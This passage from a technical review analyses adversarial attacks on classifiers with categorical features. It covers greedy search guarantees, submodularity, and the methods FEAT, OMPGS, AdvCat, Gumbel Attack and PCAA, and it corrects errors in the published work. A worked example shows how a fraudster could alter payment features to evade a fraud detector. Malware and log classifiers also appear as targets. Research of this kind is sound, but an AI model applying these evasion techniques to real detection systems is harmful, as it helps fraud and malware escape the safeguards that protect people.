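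The guarantee is somewhat better for small budgets. With two changes, at most (1/2)² = 25% of the gap remains, so greedy search achieves at least 75% of the best gain. The guarantee is 70% for three changes and 67% for five. In the example with six warning signs, greedy search achieved five sixths of the best gain, or 83%.

### A good share of the gain may not change the label

An attacker needs a wrong label, and 63% of the best gain may not be enough to produce one. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.05, and the best attack raises it to 0.65. The best gain is 0.60, so the guaranteed probability is only 0.05 + 0.63 × 0.60 = 0.43. This is below 0.5, so the record could keep its original label. The 67% guarantee for five changes raises the figure only to 0.45. In this example, the general guarantee ensures a new label only if the best attack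 reaches a probability of about 0.76.

Whether *f* is submodular also depends on how the attacker measures success. The payment's country and device contribute separately to the fraud score, so the effects of changing them add up. But changing the country alone raises the loss by about 0.10 and changing the device alone raises it by about 0.08, while changing both raises it by 0.32. This is because the loss rises faster as the score drops, so each further reduction in the score adds more to the loss. The probability of "genuine" also has increasing returns until it reaches one half, and this is the range the attacker has to cross.

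Greedy search makes the same choices with all three measures, because with two labels they rank the candidates in the same order. For an additive classifier, it would find the best attack with any of them, although only the score satisfies the diminishing-returns condition for the guarantee. Diminishing returns are therefore sufficient for greedy search to work well, but not necessary. An attacker who wants the guarantee should check for diminishing returns in the score before it is converted to a probability.

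### Two theorems about text classifiers

Lei and colleagues try to show that diminishing returns hold for two kinds of neural network. Their two theorems concern the raw score for the attacker's label.

The first is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of consecutive words. Each filter multiplies the numbers in a window's word embeddings by its weights, adds a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. The network keeps each filter's highest response anywhere in the text, multiplies these responses by output weights and adds them up. Lei and colleagues state that *f* is submodular under these conditions:

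- The windows do not overlap.
- No output weight is negative.
- The attacker uses only replacements that raise every filter's weighted sum or leave it unchanged.
- The activation function never decreases.
- The network has no dropout (random switching off of units) and no softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities.

The argument works if each window covers one word and each word has only one allowed replacement. A filter's highest response can only rise as the attacker replaces more words. Another replacement adds only the amount by which its own response exceeds the current highest, so it adds less when the highest is already large. The same holds for a sum of the filters' highest responses with nonnegative weights.

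However, the theorem is false as stated when a word has several possible replacements. Suppose a payment classifier has three filters, each with an output weight of 1 and a starting response of 0. One new merchant raises filters 1 and 2 to a response of 1, and another raises only filter 3. Changing the device raises filter 1, and changing the country raises filter 2.

| Features that may change | Best score |
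|---|---|
| Merchant | 2 |
| Merchant and device | 2 |
| Merchant and country | 2 |
| Merchant, device and country | 3 |

Adding the country gains nothing when the attacker can change only the merchant, but it gains 1 when the attacker can also change the device. With all three, the attacker can switch to the merchant that raises filter 3 and use the device and the country to raise the other two filters. The published proof doesn't account for this switch because it holds the earlier replacements fixed when comparing scores before and after adding a feature.

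Returns can also increase when a filter's window covers two or more words. Suppose a window covers both merchant and card type, and the filter outputs max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is 1 for an office supplier and *b* is 1 for a corporate card. Both start at 0. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1, even though all the stated conditions hold. The proof extends the one-word case by treating each window as a single unit, which works only if the attacker's budget also counts windows instead of words.

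The second theorem is about recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a hidden state, the numbers they carry from one word to the next. Here the hidden state is a single number *h*:

*h*ₜ = φ(*wh*ₜ₋₁ + *m* · *v*ₜ₋₁ + *b*)

The vector *v* is the current word's embedding, φ is the activation function, and *w*, *m* and *b* are parameters. The network multiplies the last hidden state by a number *y* to get the score. Lei and colleagues prove that *f* is submodular if *w* and *y* are positive and φ is non-decreasing and concave, meaning its slope never increases.

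For example, let φ leave its input unchanged up to 2 and output 2 for anything higher. Let *w* = *y* = 1, *b* = 0 and the original score be 0, and suppose two replacements each add 1.5 to the hidden state. Either one alone gives a score of 1.5, but both together give 2, so the second adds only 0.5. This theorem allows several replacements per word. Every word affects the score through one number, so the replacement that raises this number most is best whatever the attacker does to the other words.

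Real classifiers are far from meeting these conditions. Ordinary training produces both positive and negative weights. The common activation functions tanh and sigmoid are concave only for positive inputs, and ReLU is convex. Lei and colleagues' experiments used a convolutional network with three-word windows, which usually move one word at a time and so overlap. They also used a recurrent network with 512 hidden units instead of one.

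In those experiments, testing combinations of up to five replacements together worked better than changing one word at a time. With up to 20% of words replaced, the combination search fooled the convolutional network on 45.4% of news items, compared with 28.4% for changing one word at a time. Interactions between words could explain the difference, but Lei and colleagues suggest it came from the 5% dropout they left on during the attack, which adds noise that can hide the effect of a single replacement.

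### How far from submodular?

A classifier can violate diminishing returns slightly or severely. The submodularity ratio γ, which Das and Kempe introduced in 2011, measures how severe the violation is. Wang and colleagues applied it to attacks on categorical data in 2020. For a set *S* of features already available and a set *A* of up to *k* others, it compares two quantities:

(sum of the gains from adding each feature in *A* to *S* separately) / (gain from adding all of *A* to *S* together)

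γ is the lowest value of this fraction over all choices of *S* and *A* with a positive joint gain. It cannot exceed 1, because the two quantities are equal when *A* has one feature. It equals 1 if *f* is submodular and drops towards 0 as joint gains exceed separate ones.

Greedy search achieves at least 1 − *e*^(−γ) of the best gain. This is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1. The proof is the same as before, except that each round closes at least γ/ε of the remaining gap instead of 1/ε.

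The payment's lowest fraction comes from the merchant and card type. Measured by the reduction in the fraud score, γ is 0.9/3.4, or about 0.26, so the bound is 23%. Greedy search lowers the score by 2.2, which is 65% of the possible 3.4. The bound is much lower because it has to hold for every problem with the same γ, including those where no other features are worth changing. If the country and device lowered the score by only 0.7 and 0.6, γ would still be 0.26, but greedy search would achieve only 38% of the best reduction.

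Measuring success by the loss lowers all these figures, even though greedy search makes the same two changes. γ falls to about 0.06 and the bound to 6%, while greedy search achieves 37% of the best gain.

If two changes have no effect separately but change the label together, γ is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing. The worst case for black-box attackers was an example of this.

Wang and colleagues call the attacker's objective weakly submodular whenever γ is below 1, and Bao and colleagues (2022) describe the attack as weakly submodular maximization "in nature". By Wang and colleagues' definition, every non-decreasing *f* is either submodular or weakly submodular, so calling an attack weakly submodular is not very informative unless γ is also known to be well above 0.

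### Can curvature replace checking every set?

Computing γ from its definition means checking an enormous number of sets, including the best attack, which is the work a fast search is meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues instead try to derive a lower bound on γ from the classifier's curvature.

They treat the 0/1 entries of a one-hot vector as real numbers and compare the classifier's output with a straight-line extrapolation from some point. Two numbers, *m* and *M*, describe the curvature. After a move of length *r*, the output lies below the line by between *mr*²/2 and *Mr*²/2. If *m* is positive, the output always curves downwards, and their theorem gives γ ≥ *m*/*M*. They also describe the attack as submodular in this case.

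Neither claim holds for an attacker who can only make whole substitutions, as the payment example shows. The bank could reuse the term that made the subset-sum score convex, *z*² − *z* for a 0/1 entry *z*, and subtract 10(*z*² − *z*) for every one-hot entry from the amount by which changes lower the fraud score. Every valid payment would keep its score, so γ would still be 0.26, but the function would now curve strongly downwards between 0 and 1. The only other curvature comes from the product that represents the merchant and card interaction, which gives *m* = 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 and *M* = 20 + 2.5 = 22.5. The theorem would then give a lower bound of 0.78 for γ. A larger multiple than 10 would bring *m*/*M* arbitrarily close to 1, still without changing the score of any valid payment.

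The theorem builds on work by Elenberg and colleagues about choosing variables for a statistical model. In that work, the method can give a chosen variable any real coefficient, so it can still take a small, useful step when the function is curved. A fraudster changing a categorical feature can't take a small step, such as moving a tenth of the way to an office supplier.

This objection does not affect the definition of γ or the bound 1 − *e*^(−γ), because neither depends on curvature. But a smooth classifier is not necessarily easy to attack with greedy search, and the attacker needs information about the actual substitutions to know whether γ is high.

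### The cost of evaluating *f*

The guarantees also assume that greedy search uses the exact value of *f*(*S*), the best objective over all the values that the features in *S* could take. The first round takes little compute because each set has only one feature. In the second round on an IPS sequence, greedy search pairs each of the 19 remaining steps with the chosen one, and each pair has 1,103² combinations of actions, which makes about 23 million combinations across the 19 pairs. The third round has about 24 billion.

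Most greedy attacks avoid this by fixing each new value as soon as they choose it, which takes about 21,000 evaluations in the second round. This shortcut can miss an interaction even when the search picks the right features. Suppose changing the merchant to a florist lowers the payment's score by 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the office supplier, but the florist does not interact with the corporate card. A search that starts with the merchant picks the florist. If it then changes the card, the total reduction is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Evaluating *f* exactly for the same two features would give 3.4, with the office supplier as the merchant.

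Lei and colleagues say that greedy search takes polynomial time when *f* is submodular. This is true if *f* can be evaluated quickly, as it can for their one-unit recurrent network. Otherwise, if each feature has *d* possible values, the number of combinations to check when evaluating *f*(*S*) grows as *d* to the power of the size of *S*.

Wang and colleagues reduce the computation by letting *S* contain particular substitutions, such as "change step 3 to action 17", instead of whole features. Each round adds one substitution and checks every subset of the substitutions collected so far, so the search can drop an earlier choice that no longer helps. A later round can also add a second substitution for the same step, and the evaluation uses whichever is better.

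The number of subsets doubles with every round. On IPS, the first round takes 22,040 evaluations, the second about 44,000 and the fifth about 353,000. All five rounds take at most about 683,000 evaluations, while an exhaustive search over five changes has 2.5 × 10¹⁹ candidates. With a budget of 14, however, the search has to check up to 8,192 subsets for each new substitution in the last round. The guarantee for this version depends on the γ of substitutions, which can differ from the γ of features.

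### Wang and colleagues' experiment

Wang and colleagues presented their experiment at a conference in August 2020. They wanted to test whether a classifier closer to submodular is easier to attack. On both IPS and EHR they trained three versions of an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that uses multiplying units called gates to control what it remembers:

- LSTM is the ordinary version, with no restriction on its parameters.
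- LSTM-Sub must have positive parameters, following Lei and colleagues' theorem for recurrent networks.
- LSTM-Noise has every parameter below −1 replaced by a random positive value, to make its output less smooth.

Wang and colleagues call LSTM-Sub strictly submodular, but the theorem they rely on covers a network with one hidden unit and no gates. An LSTM multiplies its internal values by its gates, and a product of two rising values can have increasing returns even when every parameter is positive. A safer claim is that the constraint pushes the network towards submodularity.

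The attacks targeted 1,000 IPS sequences and 500 patient records. The time limit was one hour for full greedy search and 60 seconds for the faster variants. The table includes two of the faster variants, one that uses the gradient to shortlist candidates in each round and one that draws its shortlist at random. Here, both shortlists contain two candidates, and the required probability for the wrong label is 0.5.

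| Measure | LSTM | LSTM-Noise | LSTM-Sub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on IPS | 0.960 | 0.967 | 0.887 |
| Accuracy on EHR | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.930 |
| Average changes on IPS, full greedy search | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Average changes on EHR, full greedy search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average changes on IPS, gradient shortlist | 2.12 | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Average changes on EHR, gradient shortlist | 2.06 | 2.97 | 1.64 |
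| Success rate on EHR, random shortlist | 10% | 6% | 45% |

LSTM-Sub was the easiest to attack with either shortlist. On IPS, the positive parameters also reduced its accuracy from 0.960 to 0.887, which is a reason to avoid them even without attackers. This loss of accuracy could explain part of the difference in attack results on IPS, since a worse classifier may be less sure of its correct labels. On EHR, however, LSTM and LSTM-Sub are almost equally accurate, and LSTM-Sub was still easier to attack.

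LSTM-Noise was slightly easier to attack than the ordinary LSTM on IPS and harder on EHR. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the added noise, which they say makes the results depend more on the data and less on the form of the classifier.

It is harder to say that submodularity caused the differences. Full greedy search succeeded on every record. For the ordinary LSTM and LSTM-Sub, it needed an average of 1.00 changes on both datasets, so one substitution was enough on practically every record. When one change is enough, the first round of greedy search finds it for any classifier, whether γ is 1 or 0. The guarantees concern attacks that need several changes, and almost none of these did.

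The faster variants needed more changes because their shortlists often left out a substitution that would have worked alone. Their results depend on how many single changes flip the label and how well the gradient identifies those changes. Positive parameters could improve both without producing diminishing returns, for example by making most changes push the output in the same direction. Measuring γ for the three classifiers would have distinguished between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues compare only attack results.

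The table oddly shows that full greedy search needed an average of 1.20 changes for LSTM-Noise on IPS at a required probability of 0.5, but only 1.00 when Wang and colleagues raised the requirement to 0.7. An attack that reaches 0.7 has also reached 0.5, so reaching 0.7 can't take fewer changes on the same records.

How easily these attacks succeed also depends on the classifier. On Xu and colleagues' IPS classifier, the single change that produced the highest loss succeeded on only about two thirds of records.

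### One set of changes for many records

Wang and colleagues also look for a single set of category values useful for attacking many records. For each record *r*, they define *g*ᵣ(*S*) as the best objective value achievable with the changes in *S*, then search for the set with the highest sum over all records. If every *g*ᵣ has a submodularity ratio of at least γ, so does the sum, so the bound for greedy search on single records also applies to the whole collection.

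On LSTM-Sub, the search selected 5 of the 1,103 actions in IPS and 7 of the 4,130 diagnosis codes in EHR. Wang and colleagues also ranked actions and codes by sensitivity, changing one value at a time and averaging the change in the classifier's output. Three of the five selected actions and five of the seven selected codes were in the more sensitive half. They take this overlap as evidence that attacks reveal what a classifier relies on.

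The evidence for this is weak. If the search had picked actions at random, 2.5 of the 5 would be expected in the top half of the ranking. At least five of the seven codes would fall there by chance about 23% of the time. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the most sensitive 12% of values, which include two of the five actions and three of the seven codes. Random picks would include at least two actions about 11% of the time and at least three codes about 4% of the time.

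### Checking a classifier for interactions

Greedy attacks often succeed even when nothing guarantees that they will. Yang and colleagues report that changing five characters with Greedy Attack, which rates features one at a time, reduced the accuracy of character-based convolutional networks to that of random guessing.

When greedy search fails on a record, it may be because no attack exists within the budget, or because a combination of changes would work but no single change in it looked useful on its own. We can't determine which is true for newer classifiers from the tests on LSTMs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine entries through attention, which multiplies numbers computed from different positions, and there is no general reason to expect diminishing returns from such products.

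One can check a given classifier directly by sampling pairs of substitutions in different features and recording four scores: the original, the score after each change alone, and the score after both. The joint gain is measured from the original score to the best of the three altered scores, and any negative separate gain counts as zero. If the joint gain is positive, the sum of the separate gains divided by the joint gain is an upper bound on the γ of substitutions. A single pair with a low ratio shows that the guarantee is poor. A sample without such a pair proves much less, because an IPS sequence has about 231 million pairs and the attacker may need only one strong interaction.

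## How do practical attacks trade strength against computation?

Most of an attack's computation goes to running the classifier. Full greedy search, which tries each new change together with every subset of the earlier ones, can need hundreds of thousands of runs to make five changes to an IPS sequence. Other attacks use less computation by trying only a few features, using earlier trials to decide what to try next, or replacing the search with gradient steps on probabilities. Each of these shortcuts can miss changes that would have worked.

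The attacks and scores in this section date from 2018 to 2023, and most of the classifiers were LSTMs or small convolutional networks. The scores are useful for comparing attacks on those classifiers, but not for predicting how well the attacks would work on current ones.

### Searching a shortlist of features

Greedy Attack, by Yang and colleagues, first picks the *k* features whose masking affects the prediction most, then replaces each one in turn with the value that works best. With *n* features and *d* candidate values, this takes about *n* + *kd* runs of the classifier. For a 400-word film review and 500 candidate words, changing five words takes 400 + 5 × 500 = 2,900 runs. Trying every replacement for every word in each of five rounds would take about a million runs.

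Lei and colleagues shortlist words by gradient and then test their replacements jointly:

1. Compute the gradient of the target label's probability with respect to each word's embedding.
2. Keep the five words with the longest gradient vectors.
3. Try every combination of replacements for those five words, including leaving some unchanged.
4. Keep the best text, recompute the gradient and repeat until the target label's probability reaches 0.7 or the attack has changed 20% of the words.

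Testing combinations lets the attack find interactions between shortlisted words, but it is only practical when each word has few possible replacements. Five words with 15 replacements each give 16⁵ combinations, or about a million, counting the original words. The filters for meaning and grammar can reduce this number.

On a convolutional network, this attack fooled the classifier on 45.3% of emails and 55.9% of Yelp reviews. Changing one word at a time fooled it on 24.9% and 45.0% and took about four times as long. Using the gradient estimate alone was fastest but fooled it on only 3.4% and 9.1%.

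Bao and colleagues use the name OMPGS for Wang and colleagues' greedy search with a gradient shortlist. In each round, it ranks the candidates by gradient, keeps the top *L*, and tests each one with every subset of the changes already made. With *L* = 10, five rounds take 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 310 runs. Full greedy search, which Bao and colleagues call FSGS, would take about 576,000 runs for five changes to an IPS sequence, according to their formula. The number of runs in OMPGS still doubles with each round, so it needs a lot of computation when many changes are allowed.

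### Bandit search

FEAT, the attack that Bao and colleagues propose, is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide when to keep playing the best machine so far and when to try another. FEAT treats each feature as a machine and changing that feature as a play.

FEAT first ranks the features by gradient and keeps the top *L*. It changes each of these once and records a reward, which is the margin between the best wrong label and the true one, plus 1. For a few rounds, it then changes the feature with the highest score:

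score = average reward + √(α × variance × ln *t* / *m*) + ln *t* / *m*

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far, *m* is how often the search has chosen this feature, and α controls how much the search explores. After these rounds, FEAT ranks the features again and starts a new bandit search.

Suppose that after five rounds, with α = 4, the search has chosen the country four times, with an average reward of 0.8 and a variance of 0.02, and the device once, with a reward of 0.6. The country's score is 0.8 + 0.18 + 0.40 = 1.38, and the device's is 0.6 + 0 + 1.61 = 2.21. FEAT therefore tries the device next, even though the country has a higher average reward.

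The table gives the success rates and average times per record that Bao and colleagues report. GradAttack is their name for the attack by Lei and colleagues, and FEAT-B is a version of FEAT that chooses its shortlist at random.

| Attack | IPS, 5 changes | Malware reports, 14 changes | Health records, 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | 80%, 136 s | 88%, 435 s | 84%, 482 s |
| OMPGS | 77%, 2.0 s | 80%, 360 s | 94%, 27.5 s |
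| GradAttack | 59%, 21.2 s | 67%, 3.5 s | 94%, 2.3 s |
| FEAT-B | 74%, 19.5 s | 87%, 3.7 s | 94%, 167 s |
| FEAT | 92%, 0.28 s | 91%, 2.9 s | 94%, 0.35 s |

FEAT was the fastest on all three datasets and at least as successful as the others. The gradient shortlist helped on IPS, where FEAT-B reached only 74%. Exploration also seems to have helped there, since FEAT succeeded on 92% of sequences at α = 2 but 81% at α = 0, which removes the middle term of the score.

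The comparison with GradAttack on IPS isn't a fair test of the original method, whose main strength is testing changes jointly. GradAttack used about 2,100 runs per sequence, but just one pair of steps has 1.2 million combinations of actions, so it can't have tested changes jointly on most sequences.

Some of the reported run counts are also hard to explain. FEAT averaged 111 runs on IPS, but the paper's formula counts every value of every shortlisted feature, and trying every alternative action at a single step takes 1,102 runs.

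The reported averages for FSGS on IPS sequences, 37,000 runs and 136 seconds, seem to leave out failed attacks. FSGS failed on a fifth of the sequences, and each failure either completed all five rounds, which takes about 576,000 runs, or reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds. The failures alone would have brought the average to 115,000 runs if they had all completed five rounds, or to 200 seconds if they had all reached the limit. Leaving out failures makes an attack appear to need less computation when it fails on the records that are hardest to attack.

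On Yelp reviews, FSGS succeeded on 97% of texts when allowed six changes but 95% when allowed eight. An attacker allowed eight changes can still make only six, so the two rates probably come from different texts or conditions. A difference of two or three points between attacks is not strong evidence that one is stronger.

### What the regret bound says about FEAT

Bao and colleagues support FEAT with a bound on its regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the feature with the highest expected reward. After *T* rounds, they bound the expected regret by

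Σ [8(δ²/Δ + 2) ln *T* + αΔ/(α − 2)]

The sum is over the shortlisted features that are worse than the best one. For each, δ² is the variance of its rewards and Δ is how far its expected reward is below the best feature's.

The bound is too loose to be informative for such short searches. The authors set the length of each bandit search to a third of the budget, which is about two rounds for five changes. Rewards lie between 0 and 2, so two rounds can lose at most 4, but the bound for *T* = 2 and a single inferior feature is at least 16 × ln 2, or about 11. Even with only one inferior feature, the bound doesn't fall below the largest possible loss until at least 27 rounds.

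Low regret also wouldn't guarantee a strong attack. It means the search mostly chose the feature with the highest expected reward, while an attack has to change several features that work well together. In the payment example, the country is the best single feature to change, but the best pair is the merchant and card type.

The bound also assumes that each feature's rewards come from a fixed distribution. In an attack, the reward for changing one feature can depend on which others have already changed. For example, changing the payment's card type lowers the fraud score by 0.4 if nothing else has changed, but by 2.9 after the merchant has changed. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that rewards drift and that they have not proved that FEAT avoids the problem. They restart the bandit search often and report that, over a few rounds, the standard deviation of the rewards for the ten most sensitive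 features was below 1% of the average.

That measurement doesn't rule out interactions among features that look unimportant on their own. The reward also includes the effect of all the changes made so far. If the reward barely moved over several rounds, the changes made in those rounds added little to the attack.

### Bandit search without gradients

FEAT needs gradients to build its shortlist. In AdvCat, Orsini and colleagues use a bandit search that needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It tries every value of every feature once and then runs the classifier once per round, for *nd* + *T* runs in total. They compare it with full greedy search and with a greedy search that reduces computation by testing only a random subset of the features in each round.

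One target is DeepLog, an LSTM that predicts the next entry in a system log. Its accuracy was 99% on logs from HDFS, a distributed file system, when a prediction counted as correct if the true entry was among the nine most probable. With up to five changes, full greedy search reduced accuracy to 0%, the random version to 8.5%, and the bandit search to 36%. Full greedy search took the most computation and the bandit search took the least.

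Orsini and colleagues conclude that full greedy search is the strongest of the three, but their results on LIAR, a collection of short political statements, contradict this. On all six fake-news classifiers, the random version left accuracy one to four points lower than full greedy search did. The 1,000-second time limit may explain this, because a search that tests fewer features can complete more rounds within it.

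On IPS, all three attacks reduced DeepLog's accuracy to 0% when only its top prediction counted, so this test can't show which attack is strongest. DeepLog also predicts the exact next log entry, while the usual IPS task is to predict one of three labels.

### Learning a distribution over changed records

Gumbel Attack, also by Yang and colleagues, does most of its computation before it receives a text to attack. It trains one network to choose which words to change and another to choose their replacements. It can then attack a new text by running these two networks, without running the target classifier. In the paper's tests, it took the least time per text, even with its training time spread over the test set.

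Gumbel Attack's examples also fooled other networks at a similar rate. Greedy Attack was stronger against the original classifiers, but on film reviews its examples were less effective against other networks. Gumbel Attack normally needs the classifier's gradients for training, though an attacker without them can train it on the scores from Greedy Attack's trials.

Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack (PCAA), by Xu and colleagues, instead optimises probabilities separately for each record. It gives every feature *i* a distribution π*ᵢ* over its *d* values and produces a candidate by drawing each feature's value independently. PCAA adjusts the distributions to raise the expected loss, which is the average loss of the candidates they produce.

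This avoids the rounding problem, where a mixture of two categories has a higher loss than either category alone. The expected loss is an average over whole categories, so a mixture cannot raise it when neither category raises the loss.

With the other features' distributions fixed, the expected loss is a weighted average of the expected losses for one feature's *d* values. Putting all the probability on the value with the highest expected loss therefore never lowers the average. Without a limit on changes, the highest expected loss equals the highest loss of any single record.

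### How PCAA computes its gradients

Drawing a category at random is a jump, which has no useful gradient. PCAA replaces it with Gumbel-Softmax, which gives category *j* the weight

exp((ln π*ⱼ* + *gⱼ*)/τ) / (sum of the same expression over all *d* categories)

The temperature τ is a positive number. The noise *gⱼ* is −ln(−ln *u*), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, each category's chance of getting the largest weight equals its probability.

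Suppose the merchant's distribution is 0.6 for jeweller, 0.3 for pharmacy and 0.1 for petrol station, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the logarithms gives −0.31, 0.30 and −2.60, so this draw selects the pharmacy. At τ = 1, the weights are 0.34, 0.62 and 0.03. At τ = 0.1, the pharmacy's weight is 0.998, so the weights are close to a one-hot vector. With the noise fixed, the weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient of the loss can pass through them.

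PCAA repeats these steps for a set number of rounds:

1. Draw several nearly one-hot records.
2. Run the classifier forwards and backwards on each of them, and average the gradients.
3. Move the distributions in the direction that raises the expected loss, minus a penalty for changing too many features.
4. Clip the weights that define the distributions to between 0 and a large constant *C*.

The last step of the published algorithm contains a mistake. It takes the larger of each weight and *C*, which would raise every weight to at least *C*, whereas capping the weights at *C* requires taking the smaller.

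After the last round, PCAA draws whole records from the distributions. But it computes its gradients from mixtures of categories, and the loss at a mixture can poorly predict the loss at a single category. A lower temperature brings the mixtures closer to real records but makes the gradients less stable.

PCAA can also find some interactions that a gradient at the original record misses. In the payment example, let *p* be the probability of drawing a corporate card. Changing the merchant to an office supplier then lowers the fraud score by 0.5 + 2.5*p* on average. This is 0.5 at *p* = 0, less than the 1.2 from changing the country, but 1.5 at *p* = 0.4. The attack can find the pair if it draws the corporate card often enough, but this is much less likely when features have many values. If every IPS action starts with the same probability, a particular pair of actions at two steps comes up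 about once in 1.2 million draws.

### What the penalty guarantees

Xu and colleagues use a penalty to keep the number of drawn records that exceed the budget small. The number of changed features has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a sum of cross-entropies, one per feature, each equal to −ln *qᵢ*, where *qᵢ* is the probability of keeping the original value. The penalty is λ times the amount by which this sum exceeds a cap ζ, and it is zero when the sum is below the cap.

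The sum is never smaller than the expected number of changes. Feature *i* changes with probability 1 − *qᵢ*, and −ln *qᵢ* ≥ 1 − *qᵢ* for any probability. Adding this up over all features gives

expected number of changes ≤ sum of cross-entropies ≤ ζ

whenever the distributions respect the cap. Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative random number reaches ε with a probability of at most its mean divided by ε. The chance of ε or more changes is therefore at most ζ/ε. Since the budget allows exactly ε changes, the chance of exceeding it is at most ζ/(ε + 1). For ζ = 1 and ε = 5, this is 17%.

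The true chance can be much lower. If each of the 20 steps in an IPS sequence contributes 0.05 to a total of 1, each step has about a 4.9% chance of changing. The chance of six or more changes is then about 0.03%.

The cap also has a side effect that limits the attack. PCAA draws the features independently, so the sum of the cross-entropies is minus the logarithm of the probability that nothing changes. With a cap of ζ, at least a share e^(−ζ) of the draws are therefore the original record, or 37% for ζ = 1.

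The more likely a feature is to change, the more of the cap it uses up. A feature that changes with 50% probability contributes 0.69, one that changes with 90% probability contributes 2.3, and one that always changes contributes infinity. A distribution that always changes one feature and no others would therefore violate any finite cap, although Xu and colleagues say that the cap "equivalently" limits the number of changes.

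Small caps therefore make it hard to use the whole budget. The table gives the highest possible chance that one draw makes five chosen changes, along with Markov's bound on the chance of exceeding a budget of five.

| Cap ζ | Highest chance of making all five changes | Bound on exceeding the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 42% |
| 5 | 10% | 83% |
| 11.5 | 59% | None |

PCAA needs a high cap to produce strong attacks often, but Markov's inequality then gives little or no guarantee that the attacks stay within the budget, so in practice PCAA checks each drawn record. Xu and colleagues try several caps from a fixed list and draw 100 records for each. The attack counts as successful if any of these records is within the budget and the classifier mislabels it.

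### PCAA against four searches

Xu and colleagues compare PCAA with four searches that first choose ε features and then look for the best values. SA (search attack) and GA (greedy attack) try every value of every feature and keep the ε features that affect the loss most. GSA and GGA use gradients to choose the features. The table counts each forward or backward pass as one unit of computation per record and leaves out constant factors.

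| Attack | How it chooses features | How it chooses values | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | Loss | All combinations | *nd* + *d*^ε |
| GA | Loss | One feature at a time | *nd* + ε*d* |
| GSA | Gradient | All combinations | 1 + *d*^ε |
| GGA | Gradient | One feature at a time | 1 + ε*d* |
| PCAA | Probabilities | Probabilities | Constant |

PCAA's constant is the number of rounds times the number of records drawn per round. It doesn't depend on *n*, *d* or ε, but each pass takes more work when there are more categories. On an IPS sequence, for example, each pass handles 22,060 weights.

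These are the success rates and average times:

| Attack | IPS, ε = 1 | IPS, ε = 2 | IPS, ε = 5 | AG's News, ε = 4 | Splice, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 66.1%, 38.5 s | 81.2%, 2,028 s | Over 10 hours | 83.1%, 19,160 s | 92.6%, 8.3 s |
| GA | 66.1%, 35.4 s | 71.3%, 38.1 s | 91.2%, 43.2 s | 74.5%, 15.7 s | 83.7%, 0.9 s |
| GSA | 41.5%, 2.1 s | 75.5%, 1,022 s | Over 10 hours | 79.2%, 7,551 s | 82.5%, 3.6 s |
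| GGA | 41.5%, 2.1 s | 63.7%, 2.0 s | 82.4%, 4.6 s | 67.5%, 0.6 s | 80.5%, 0.04 s |
| PCAA | 67.6%, 14.0 s | 80.5%, 13.8 s | 96.6%, 14.6 s | 84.7%, 17.8 s | 92.9%, 3.0 s |

With two changes allowed on IPS, PCAA came within one percentage point of SA's success rate and took less than 1% as long. PCAA's running time hardly changed as more changes were allowed, while SA became impractical at three. PCAA has less of an advantage when features have few values. On Splice with three changes, SA succeeded on 86.6% of fragments in 1.4 seconds, and PCAA succeeded on 86.1% in 3.2 seconds.

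The first column also shows how much relying on the gradient can lower an attack's success rate. With one change, GSA tries every action at the step with the largest gradient, while SA considers every step. GSA was about 18 times faster, but its success rate was 25 percentage points lower. On roughly a quarter of the sequences, GSA found no successful change at the step it chose, although a change at another step would have worked.

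### How strong were the rival searches?

SA tries all combinations of values, but only for the features it has already chosen. With two changes on IPS, it searches one of the 190 pairs of steps. In the payment example, it would never try the best pair, the merchant and card type. Matching SA therefore doesn't show that PCAA is close to the best possible attack.

Splice is small enough to check every candidate with up to two changes. Each fragment has about 28,600 of them, and SA's times on this dataset imply about 330 classifier runs per second, so the check would take about a minute and a half per fragment. It would show exactly how often each attack fails when a successful change exists.

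GA is also weaker than ordinary greedy search, because it chooses all its features at the start and doesn't reconsider them after each change. Ordinary greedy search retries every remaining step in each round, which would take about 99,000 runs for five changes to an IPS sequence. SA's times on IPS imply about 600 runs per second, so the search would take under three minutes. Xu and colleagues don't include ordinary greedy search in their comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of PCAA's lead over GA comes from using probabilities.

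The running times also depend on the implementation. SA and GSA try equally many combinations of values for the same number of changes, but SA took about twice as long as GSA with two changes on IPS. The first stage is too short to explain the difference. A graphics processor can classify many candidates at once, which would speed up all four searches. The searches probably made little use of this, since the rate was only 600 runs per second.

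PCAA slightly outperforms SA on IPS when only one feature may be changed. This is probably because SA returns only the record with the highest loss, according to the appendix by Xu and colleagues, and the classifier can still label that record correctly. PCAA succeeds if the classifier mislabels any of its hundreds of draws.

Another possible reason is that SA ranks features by the "largest change" in the loss, according to the appendix. If this includes decreases, SA may select a feature that can lower the loss a lot but can't raise it much. Letting SA stop at the first candidate with a wrong label would easily fix either problem, with no extra runs of the classifier.

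Other results in the same paper suggest that the repeated attempts matter. An appendix table on defences gives success rates against an undefended AG's News classifier. The rates for the four searches are within 0.1 points of their rates for four changes in the main comparison, but PCAA's is 80.75% instead of 84.65%, which puts it below SA's 83.09%. Trying fewer caps or drawing fewer records for the defence tests could explain the drop. On film reviews, PCAA was also behind SA, at 92.3% against 94.9% for an LSTM and 81.4% against 82.0% for a convolutional network.

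### Why results on the same dataset disagree

Full greedy search against Wang and colleagues' ordinary LSTM needed one change on almost every IPS sequence. Bao and colleagues reported a success rate of only 80% for the same kind of search, even with five changes allowed.

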